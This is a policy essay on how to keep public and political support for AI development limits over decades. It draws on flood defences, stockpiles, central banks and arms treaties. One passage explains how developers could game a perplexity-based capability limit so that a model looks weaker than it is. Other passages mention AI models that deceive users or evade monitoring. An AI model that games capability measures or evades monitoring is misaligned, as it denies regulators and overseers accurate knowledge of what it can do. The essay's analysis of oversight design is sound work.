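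With a standard like this, parliament can judge the defences by more than the flood record. If the Dutch had built dikes that failed once in 100 years on average, far below their standard, the chance of no failure in the 73 years since 1953 would still be 48%. Inspectors can check the dikes against the standard without waiting for a flood. In 2011 a national review found that about a third of the main defences did not meet it, although the sea had not broken through any of them. Because the standard was law, a minister who wanted to cut the budget would have had to explain why the government was not complying with it.

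The money is also hard to divert. The 21 water boards hold elections and collect taxes that they may spend only on water. Since 2013 a national Delta Fund has set money aside for water projects years ahead. Parliament could still reduce the fund, but people would notice. The boards and the national water agency strengthen the main defences together, and all of these defences must meet the standards by 2050 (Delta Programme's *Delta Plan*). The national government and the boards split most of the cost equally.

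The boards also act as a permanent lobby for prevention. When the government's delta commissioner, Co Verdaas, called for more action in September 2026, one board, HHNK, published *Delta Program Review Highlights the Need for Additional Measures and Decisions*, asking for more investment in fresh water. The boards employ people to read such reviews, which few voters follow.

Even so, the Dutch have at times fallen behind on flood protection. In the 1970s and 1980s, residents who wanted to save old houses and the landscape delayed work on the river dikes. Then the rivers rose in 1993 and again in 1995, when about 250,000 people had to leave their homes, and parliament passed an emergency law to speed up the work. The calm since 1953 has therefore included timely reminders of the danger.

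Without a strict standard, preventive work can fall behind, as it did with fresh water in the Netherlands. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Implementation of freshwater measures delayed* (2026) found that nearly three-quarters of the measures it examined from 2015 to 2021 were late, and that those on the main water system were three years late on average. The auditors blamed weak direction from the minister, among other things. Drought policy is newer and the projects are different, so the missing standard may explain only part of the delay.

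Verdaas thinks water spending has to at least double, to 2% of national income, because of climate change. Maintaining a programme for 70 years is easier than doubling it, and AI controls might also need to grow as methods improve.

### Why Finland kept its stocks and Sweden sold them

During the Cold War, Finland and Sweden stored food, fuel and medical supplies in case of war or a blockade. Neither belonged to NATO, and both worried mainly about the Soviet Union. After it broke up, Finland kept most of its stocks, while Sweden sold most of its own.

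In the 1990s, Swedish governments concluded that an invasion was very unlikely and that they would have years of warning if this changed. They therefore closed or sold food stockpiles and emergency hospitals, and relied on open markets for supplies instead. Sweden kept oil reserves because international rules required it to. When it ended its state pharmacy monopoly in 2009, nobody took over the company's responsibility for storing medicines. The government resumed planning for war only in 2015, after Russia had annexed Crimea.

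Finland set up its National Emergency Supply Agency in 1993, as Sweden was starting to cut back. The agency kept about six months' worth of grain and several months' worth of imported fuel. It works with more than a thousand companies, which help plan how their industries would function in a crisis.

The simplest explanation for the difference is geography. Finland shares a border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia and fought the Soviet Union twice between 1939 and 1944, whereas Sweden has not fought a war since 1814. Finnish governments still saw Russia as a danger after the Soviet Union ended. European Union membership does not explain the difference, because both countries joined in 1995.

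Funding may also have helped. A small levy on fuel and electricity pays for the Finnish stocks through a fund outside the ordinary state budget. For many years the levy on petrol was about two-thirds of a cent per litre, so a driver who bought 1,000 litres a year paid less than €7, an amount few people would campaign against. The Swedish stocks had no comparable income and had to compete with other spending during Sweden's deep recession in the early 1990s. Finland kept its stocks despite an even worse recession.

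These explanations are hard to separate, because a country that fears its neighbour is also more likely to create a secure fund. With only two countries to compare, nobody can tell whether the levy would have saved the Swedish stocks.

In March 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, Finland opened its medical stocks and sent masks to hospitals. Some of the masks were years old, though the Finnish agency said they still worked. Swedish hospitals and care homes ran short of protective equipment, and the government had to tell a national agency to find more while other countries were also trying to buy it. An official Swedish commission later called the country's preparedness inadequate.

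The Finnish agency's stocks were too small for a long pandemic, and its director resigned in April 2020 after the agency agreed to spend about €10 million on masks, some of which turned out to be unfit for hospitals. By the end of that year, Sweden had eight or nine times as many reported Covid-19 deaths per person as Finland, but masks can explain only a small part of the difference, because Sweden had much looser restrictions in the spring and the virus was already widespread there when the government acted.

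Sweden's decision to give up its emergency stocks was less foolish than it looked in 2020, because it saved about 25 years of storage costs while nobody invaded or blockaded the country. If Sweden made a mistake, it was to treat the stocks as protection against only one danger. Finland had kept its stocks mainly because of Russia, and they turned out to be useful against a virus. AI controls might last longer if they also had a second use, for instance if the same inspections helped protect data centres from hackers.

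### Handing the decision to an independent body

One way to protect prevention from short-sighted politics is to remove it from politicians' control, and central banks are the usual model. A government that controls interest rates may be tempted to lower them before an election and leave the inflation to its successor. Many countries have therefore given the decision to officials with long terms whom ministers cannot easily dismiss.

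The evidence that making an agency independent works is fairly good but not conclusive. In 1993 the economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no worse growth. Another economist, Adam Posen, replied that independence might not be the cause. Banks and other lenders strongly opposed inflation in some countries, and they could have secured both an independent central bank and low inflation there. If so, an independent AI agency without powerful supporters would not be safe for long.

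Independence also needs political support. In August 2025 President Trump became the first president to try to dismiss a governor of the Federal Reserve, Lisa Cook. He did so even though a century-old law protected her and the central bank has far more defenders than an AI agency would.

The main objection to independent agencies is that voters should be able to remove the people who make important decisions for them. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argued in *Unelected Power* (2018) that legislators should delegate to an independent agency only if they can set it a clear goal and check whether it is meeting that goal. He also argued that legislators should keep the big choices about values for themselves.

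Central banks come fairly close to meeting this test. Many target 2% inflation, and anyone can look up the latest figure. When prices rose quickly in 2021 and 2022, the public could see that central banks had missed their targets. An AI agency told to prevent a catastrophe would have no such figure to show. It would also have to decide how much extra risk a new cancer drug is worth, which is the kind of choice that elected politicians should make.

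Insulating an agency from voters could also keep a control in place too long, because voters who resented the control would have fewer ways to change it. Some might then support a candidate who promised to abolish the agency.

Milder versions exist in the Netherlands and Denmark. The Dutch delta commissioner and the Court of Audit cannot set the water budget, but they can publicly tell parliament that it is too small or badly spent. In Denmark, parties often settle energy policy through broad agreements that last for years, with a strong role for the Danish Energy Agency. By custom, each party to an agreement can block changes until it expires. This keeps a single election from overturning the policy while leaving it in the hands of elected politicians, but the main parties must first agree.

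### What the durable cases have in common

The table compares these arrangements with limits on AI as they might look at the 2040 hearing. The entries are rough judgements.

| Arrangement | Visible danger | Secure funding | Organised beneficiaries | Cost of the control | Independent monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | High, with a new ozone hole every year | Partial, since donors renegotiate every three years | Makers of substitutes, countries that receive money | Low for most uses | Strong, but the network is shrinking |
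| Dutch flood protection | Fairly high, with land below sea level and occasional high rivers | Strong | Water boards, residents, builders | About 1% of national income for all water policy | Strong |
| Finnish emergency stocks | Fairly high, because of the border with Russia | Strong | Companies that help plan supplies | Low and widely spread | Moderate |
| Swedish emergency stocks (mostly sold) | Low after 1991 | Weak | Few | Fairly low | Moderate |
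| Independent central banks | High when prices rise | Strong, from their own income | Savers and lenders | Higher interest rates at times | Strong, through published statistics |
| AI limits in 2040 | Low if they work | Not yet decided | Few | High and probably rising | Possible, but partly secret |

In each arrangement that lasted, people could still see the danger in some form or the cost was low enough that few minded, so support did not depend on fading memories alone. The Dutch case is the most encouraging, because the Dutch still pay for flood defences even though the cost is substantial and the worst flood was long ago. But the defences mostly protect the people who pay for them, whereas much of the benefit of one country's AI controls goes to people in other countries.

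AI limits differ most from other preventive arrangements in cost. In the earlier hypothetical example, they cost about 5% of national income after ten years, five times the share the Dutch spend on water. Replacing CFCs got easier as companies developed better substitutes, whereas forgoing more capable AI would probably get harder every year.

### The danger of studying survivors

This comparison overstates the effect of good design because most of the cases were chosen for having lasted. Suppose 80 out of 100 durable arrangements had their own source of money. If 80 out of 100 collapsed arrangements had one too, there would be no reason to think from these figures that a dedicated fund helps an arrangement last. Sweden is the only failure in the table, and a single case is too few to show whether failed arrangements tend to lack the features of durable ones.

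Other arrangements that failed had some of the same features. New Orleans had a levee board with its own property tax, much like a Dutch water board. By 2005 the board was also running marinas and an airport. When Hurricane Katrina struck that year, several floodwalls collapsed before the water reached the height they were meant to withstand, mainly because federal engineers had designed them badly. The board's tax revenue had not ensured that anyone found the flaw.

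The American Superfund programme, which cleans up toxic waste, had a dedicated tax as well. Congress created it in 1980, after a scandal over a neighbourhood built beside a chemical dump, and made oil and chemical companies pay. Congress let the tax expire at the end of 1995. The fund was almost empty by 2003, so ordinary taxpayers covered most of the cost until Congress restored the chemical tax in 2021 and the oil tax in 2022. The Finnish levy has had no such gap, but it takes a few euros a year from millions of people, while the Superfund tax took large sums from companies that could afford lobbyists. A levy on AI developers would be vulnerable to lobbying for the same reason.

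## Proposals for keeping support for AI controls

A dedicated tax can protect an agency's budget, but a government can keep paying its inspectors and still loosen the limits they enforce. Some proposals therefore try to protect the rules as well, either by making them harder to repeal or by giving voters, companies and governments a continuing reason to want them.

### A treaty with no end date

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets compute limits that would need regular tightening, and it has no expiry date. Members would meet every three years to review it but would not have to vote to renew it. Changing the main text would require consensus in an Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China. A government could withdraw under the same "extraordinary events" test as in the 1972 missile defence treaty, but it would have to give 12 months' notice and,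 during that year, hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its chipmaking equipment. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could respond with sabotage or, as a last resort, air strikes.

The drafters cite several older treaties as precedents, and these have mixed records.

| Treaty | Duration | Notice to leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | No end date | One year | Never amended, though governments later negotiated further treaties |
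| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1970) | 25 years, then made permanent in 1995 | Three months | Never amended; North Korea left and built nuclear weapons |
| INF Treaty on missiles (1987) | Unlimited | Six months | The United States left in 2019, citing Russian violations |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1997) | Unlimited | 90 days | 193 members |
| MIRI's draft | Unlimited | 12 months, and the leaver gives up its chips | Not adopted |

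Leaving out an end date is probably the most useful of these measures. In 1994 the US Congress banned many assault weapons for ten years, and in 2004 it let the ban lapse although polls showed that most Americans wanted to keep it. The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it in 1995, but they had been reminded of the danger recently, when inspectors uncovered Iraq's weapons programme and North Korea threatened to leave the treaty. Countries deciding whether to renew an AI treaty in 2040 might have no such reminders.

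Scher and colleagues say that requiring consensus makes their agreement resilient to short-term pressure to relax it. This works if the two governments change their minds independently. Suppose each independently has a 10% chance in any year of wanting weaker limits. Both would then want weaker limits in only 1% of years, and the chance of this happening at least once in ten years would be about 10%. If they always changed their minds together, that chance would be about 65%. A long calm would affect both governments, since both would see the same quiet record. Consensus therefore protects the limits better against an election or a lobbying campaign in one country than against the preparedness paradox.

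The clause about chips has a similar weakness. A small country might have to comply, but the United States would hardly hand over its data centres because a treaty required it to, and China could compel it only by risking a war. If other governments had also stopped worrying about AI, they would have no reason to try.

The drafters accept that barriers to withdrawal are hard to build, and mention some stronger ones. For example, each of the two governments could have a switch that permanently disables the other's AI chips. The switches would still work after the public lost interest, but they would also let either government cripple the other's AI industry during an unrelated dispute. Governments might refuse to sign a treaty that included them.

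A related version, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, gives every member a veto over amendments but lets a 15-member council change the compute limits by majority vote. Only ten members need to attend, so six votes could approve a higher limit if the treaty agency's director-general proposed it. This flexibility is useful when the limits need to come down, but a group of governments that wanted a weaker treaty could use it to raise the limits without amending the text.

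### Making developers prove that it is safe

Another proposal is to put the burden of proof on developers. The limits would stay until developers showed that they had adequate safeguards, so a decade without incidents would not by itself be a reason to lift them.

American drug law has worked this way for more than sixty years. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because the company had not shown that it was safe. Thousands of babies in other countries were born with malformed limbs, while the United States had few such cases. In 1962 Congress responded by requiring companies to prove that new drugs work, not just that they are safe.

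This example is encouraging because the rule has lasted even though most people have forgotten the near miss that led to it. But companies keep submitting new drugs, and trials keep showing that some are useless or harmful, so the agency always has recent evidence of what the rule prevents. An agency enforcing a complete halt to AI development would have few new systems to test, and so little evidence of this kind.

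On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but developers would bear the burden of proving that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what AI models do.

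Constantin also points out that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In the short commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems harsh for an opening proposal, but without an outside judge, each company would decide whether its own evidence was good enough.

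Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a similar complaint about an earlier plan from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Karpf asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Amodei has since called for legislation, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he outlines a law that would require risk assessments, audits, and evaluators embedded in the companies. Such evaluators could be the judge that OpenAI's proposal lacks, provided the companies don't choose them.

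Even a good judge would face hard cases. METR thought the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was low but found the company's evidence inadequate. A strict burden of proof would have made Anthropic wait. Customers and politicians would press the judge to be more lenient in such cases, and the pressure would presumably grow with each year without a serious incident. The standard could then become much weaker without anyone repealing it.

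### Whether perplexity can be trusted

A burden-of-proof rule with thresholds also needs a way to measure capability. Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a text has N words and the model gives the i-th word a probability pᵢ before seeing it, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ).

Models predict tokens, which are often parts of words. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. A lower perplexity is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call pretraining loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, says this measure has held up remarkably well while many other tests of AI have become obsolete.

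Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomes the idea of shared measures and publishes Anthropic's own figures, but sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

First, loss measures only the initial stage of training, when a model learns from text. It doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. According to Kaplan's figures, reported in 凤凰网科技's Chinese news article *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

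The second drawback is that developers could raise a model's perplexity without making the model much weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a highly capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives any word containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite. Auditors would notice that, but a subtler version might get past them. Suppose a model with a perplexity of 8 learns to give a probability of one in a billion to 1% of the words in a test, and those words are chosen because they are unimportant. Its perplexity rises to about 9.6, so it looks weaker, although it can still do nearly everything it could before.

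Third, companies that could not improve the first stage of training would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has evidence that faulty training tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan works for Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, but Larsen and colleagues, from the AI Futures Project, share his worries about gaming and about progress in later training. They would still welcome the limit as a first step if a reasonable third party enforced it, because companies could add other measures later. Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

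These measures track the danger more closely, but they are easier to dispute. If a treaty relied on perplexity alone, every company could stay within the limit for ten years while its models became far more capable, and the legislator at the 2040 hearing would see a perfect record of compliance.

### Evidence that the public can see

Publishing more evidence would also help the head of the AI agency, who otherwise has nothing to show at the hearing. Aviation offers a possible model. Since 1976, American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have been able to report mistakes and near misses to a confidential system run by NASA. The aviation regulator, a separate agency, usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. The system has collected more than two million reports, so safety officials have a steady supply of evidence even in years without a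 major crash.

An incident-reporting system for AI could collect reports of models that deceived their users, broke into other computers or evaded monitoring. Amodei welcomes the White House's agreement with China on a hotline for reporting incidents, but a hotline between governments does not inform voters. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing regular figures on how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its actions, and how companies divide their computing power. These figures would change even in a year without an accident, which is useful when support for controls is at risk because nothing seems to be happening. Anthropic also plans to let independent evaluators report incidents from inside the company.

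Companies might report less if their reports led to fines or bad press. A fall in reported incidents could then mean either that AI had become safer or that companies were reporting less. Near misses can also reassure people, so an agency would need to explain how close each one came to causing serious harm.

MIRI's draft treaty would produce useful evidence but keep much of it secret. Its inspectors would test models trained within the limits, partly to learn how much capability a given amount of compute can now produce. They could share detailed results with the public only if the head of the treaty's technical body thought this might be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. Publishing a yearly summary by default would do more to maintain public support. If models within the legal limit had doubled their score on a hacking test, for instance, the head of the agency could show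 the legislator that the margin of safety was shrinking. Strict confidentiality rules need not prevent this, since the International Atomic Energy Agency publishes regular reports under such rules.

Governments can also rehearse a disaster that has not happened. In October 2016 British officials practised their response to an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus, and the report on the exercise concluded that the country was not ready for a severe pandemic. The government did not publish the report until October 2020, and officials had not finished much of the recommended work when COVID-19 arrived. Earlier publication and a deadline for the government to respond might have made the findings harder to ignore, though a minister short of money could still have ignored them.

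### The risk of manufactured alarm

An agency that depends on public fear has a reason to exaggerate. In 2002 the US government introduced a five-level, colour-coded scale for the threat of terrorism. The national level never fell below the middle one in nine years, and many people stopped paying attention. The system that replaced it in 2011 issues specific alerts that expire on a stated date unless officials renew them.

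An AI agency could adopt the same rule for its warnings, announce its tests in advance, and publish the reassuring results along with the alarming ones. Ideally a separate body would run the tests, since an agency that uses its own warnings to ask for money will look self-interested even when it is right. Honest results will sometimes weaken support for the controls, as they should if AI turns out to be safer than people feared.

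### Giving members something to lose

Some proposals rely on the benefits of membership rather than on fear. The treaty proposed in *If Anyone Builds It* would let only members own or operate AI chips that could contribute to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. Members could keep using existing AI and pursue supervised projects in areas such as medicine. The Montreal Protocol's trade rules gave countries a similar reason to join. But this incentive is weak for the United States and China, which already have the chips and could keep using them if the treaty collapsed.

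Scher and colleagues also point to a way to reduce opposition. After the Soviet Union broke up, the International Science and Technology Center paid former weapons scientists to do peaceful research so that they would not sell their skills abroad. AI researchers who lost their jobs because of a treaty could receive similar support. Otherwise, thousands of skilled people would have a personal interest in ending the treaty.

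Governments could also give citizens a share of the revenue from licensed AI. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil income since 1982, and voters defend it. In 1999, 83% of them rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on public services. But the dividend gives Alaskans little reason to want less drilling, and an AI dividend could make voters want more AI.

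A government could try to keep support for AI controls by auctioning a limited number of permits to develop AI and paying out the proceeds as a dividend. Suppose it sells 100 permits at $1 billion each, raising $100 billion. If it doubles the number of permits and the price falls to $400 million, the total drops to $80 billion, so recipients have a reason to keep the limit. If the price falls only to $600 million, the total rises to $120 billion, and they have a reason to relax it. Nobody knows how far the price would fall in a real market for AI permits.

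Companies that audit AI developers or make monitoring equipment would have a clearer interest in keeping the controls, or at least the profitable ones.

### Whether a broad coalition would hold

Many people who don't expect AI to cause human extinction still worry about their jobs, surveillance or the power of technology companies. Scher and colleagues hope some of them would support a halt for their own reasons. Support based on several worries could last longer. If each of these three had a 50% chance of staying strong until 2040, independently of the others, the chance that at least one did would be about 88%.

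In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop data centre construction. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, expressed sympathy with their concerns. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht doubts that this "momentary anti-AI coalition" of the populist left and right could last or produce good policy, and points out that moderate Democrats rejected the bill within hours. Similar alliances on other subjects, such as capping credit card interest rates, have passed few laws.

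Leicht's more serious objection is that success could be worse than failure. Groups worried about jobs and the environment have more supporters than groups worried about extinction, so they would win most of the arguments about details. Politicians facing an election would probably ban data centres at home and postpone the treaty. Chips, money and researchers would then move abroad, and development would continue beyond the reach of American voters. Leicht would instead begin with transparency rules and whistleblower protection, build up a supervised market for independent audits, and regulate further only where the audits found a problem.

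This is a good argument against rushing to adopt a national ban, but it applies less directly to keeping existing controls. Leicht accepts that a broad coalition succeeded in defending state AI laws against a federal ban, because it is easier to rally people to stop legislation. If an AI treaty has no end date, its supporters will likewise mostly need to stop others from repealing it, and they can do that without agreeing on much else.

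The objection about details still matters. A union worried about jobs might fight to keep the limits on large data centres but care little about the ban on research into more efficient training, even though the limits depend on that ban. A broad coalition could therefore preserve the visible parts of an arrangement but lose the parts that make it effective. The coalition would also struggle to lower the limits, since its members would have to agree on something new.

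### Lifting limits one at a time

If support is going to fade anyway, governments could plan to lift controls gradually and make each step reversible. Larsen and colleagues mention gradual lifting as one way to avoid a sudden jump in capability when a limit ends, and they also suggest limiting progress in methods.

MIRI's draft treaty describes how governments could join in stages, starting with voluntary declarations, then giving advance notice of large training runs, and finally accepting binding limits with inspections. Governments could leave in roughly the opposite order, raising the limits first and ending inspections and reporting last. The tests for justified relaxation would apply at each step.

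A staged exit also needs triggers for restoring the limits. Two powers in the treaty version from If Anyone Builds It would be useful here. The treaty's agency could order a pause in a whole class of training runs if monitoring revealed worrying behaviour. Its director-general could also tighten the compute limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days without further approval, as in MIRI's main draft.

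Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, United Nations sanctions would return 30 days after a participant reported a serious violation, unless the Security Council voted otherwise. Any permanent member could bring the sanctions back by vetoing a resolution to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the following month. Russia and China refused to recognise them, which shows that an automatic trigger doesn't guarantee enforcement. Restoring sanctions also didn't erase what Iran had learned about enriching uranium, just as restoring AI limits would not delete models built while the limits were lifted.

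Triggers will also produce false alarms. Suppose 5% of new models are dangerous, and a test detects nine in ten dangerous models but wrongly flags one in ten safe ones. Only about a third of the flagged models would then be dangerous. If every flag brought back all the limits for years, the public would soon lose patience. A better response to a first flag would be a short pause and a second, independent test, with longer restrictions only if the second test also flagged the model.

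### How hard repeal should be

The same features that protect a good control during a calm period also protect a mistaken one. Suppose that under an ordinary law, a government would wrongly lift AI controls 40% of the time if the danger remained, and wrongly keep them 10% of the time if the danger had gone. Suppose a treaty that is very hard to change would make these figures 10% and 60%. Let q be the chance that the danger remains, R the expected harm from wrongly lifting the controls, and K the harm from wrongly keeping them. The treaty is then better if

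0.3qR > 0.5(1 − q)K.

If the danger is as likely to remain as not, a lock on the controls makes sense when wrongly lifting them would be at least about 1.7 times as harmful as wrongly keeping them. If there is only a 10% chance that the danger remains, wrongly lifting them would have to be at least 15 times as harmful. An irreversible catastrophe could easily be that much worse than a delay in new medicines, but the expected harm of wrongly lifting the controls also depends on how likely a catastrophe is after repeal. The harm of wrongly keeping them grows with every year they stay in place, so a lock that made sense in 2030 could be too strong by 2050.

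Governments could make some controls harder to repeal than others. Inspections and incident reporting should be the hardest to repeal, because they cost much less than the limits on AI itself and without them nobody could tell whether the limits were still needed. The limits should be easier to change when an independent body finds good evidence that a change is safe. Exceptions could be easier still to approve. *If Anyone Builds It* would let two-thirds of the council approve them for uses such as medical technology, so ten governments could exempt a promising cancer project without reopening the treaty. If the treaty had no way to correct mistakes such as blocking that project, governments would have a stronger reason to leave.
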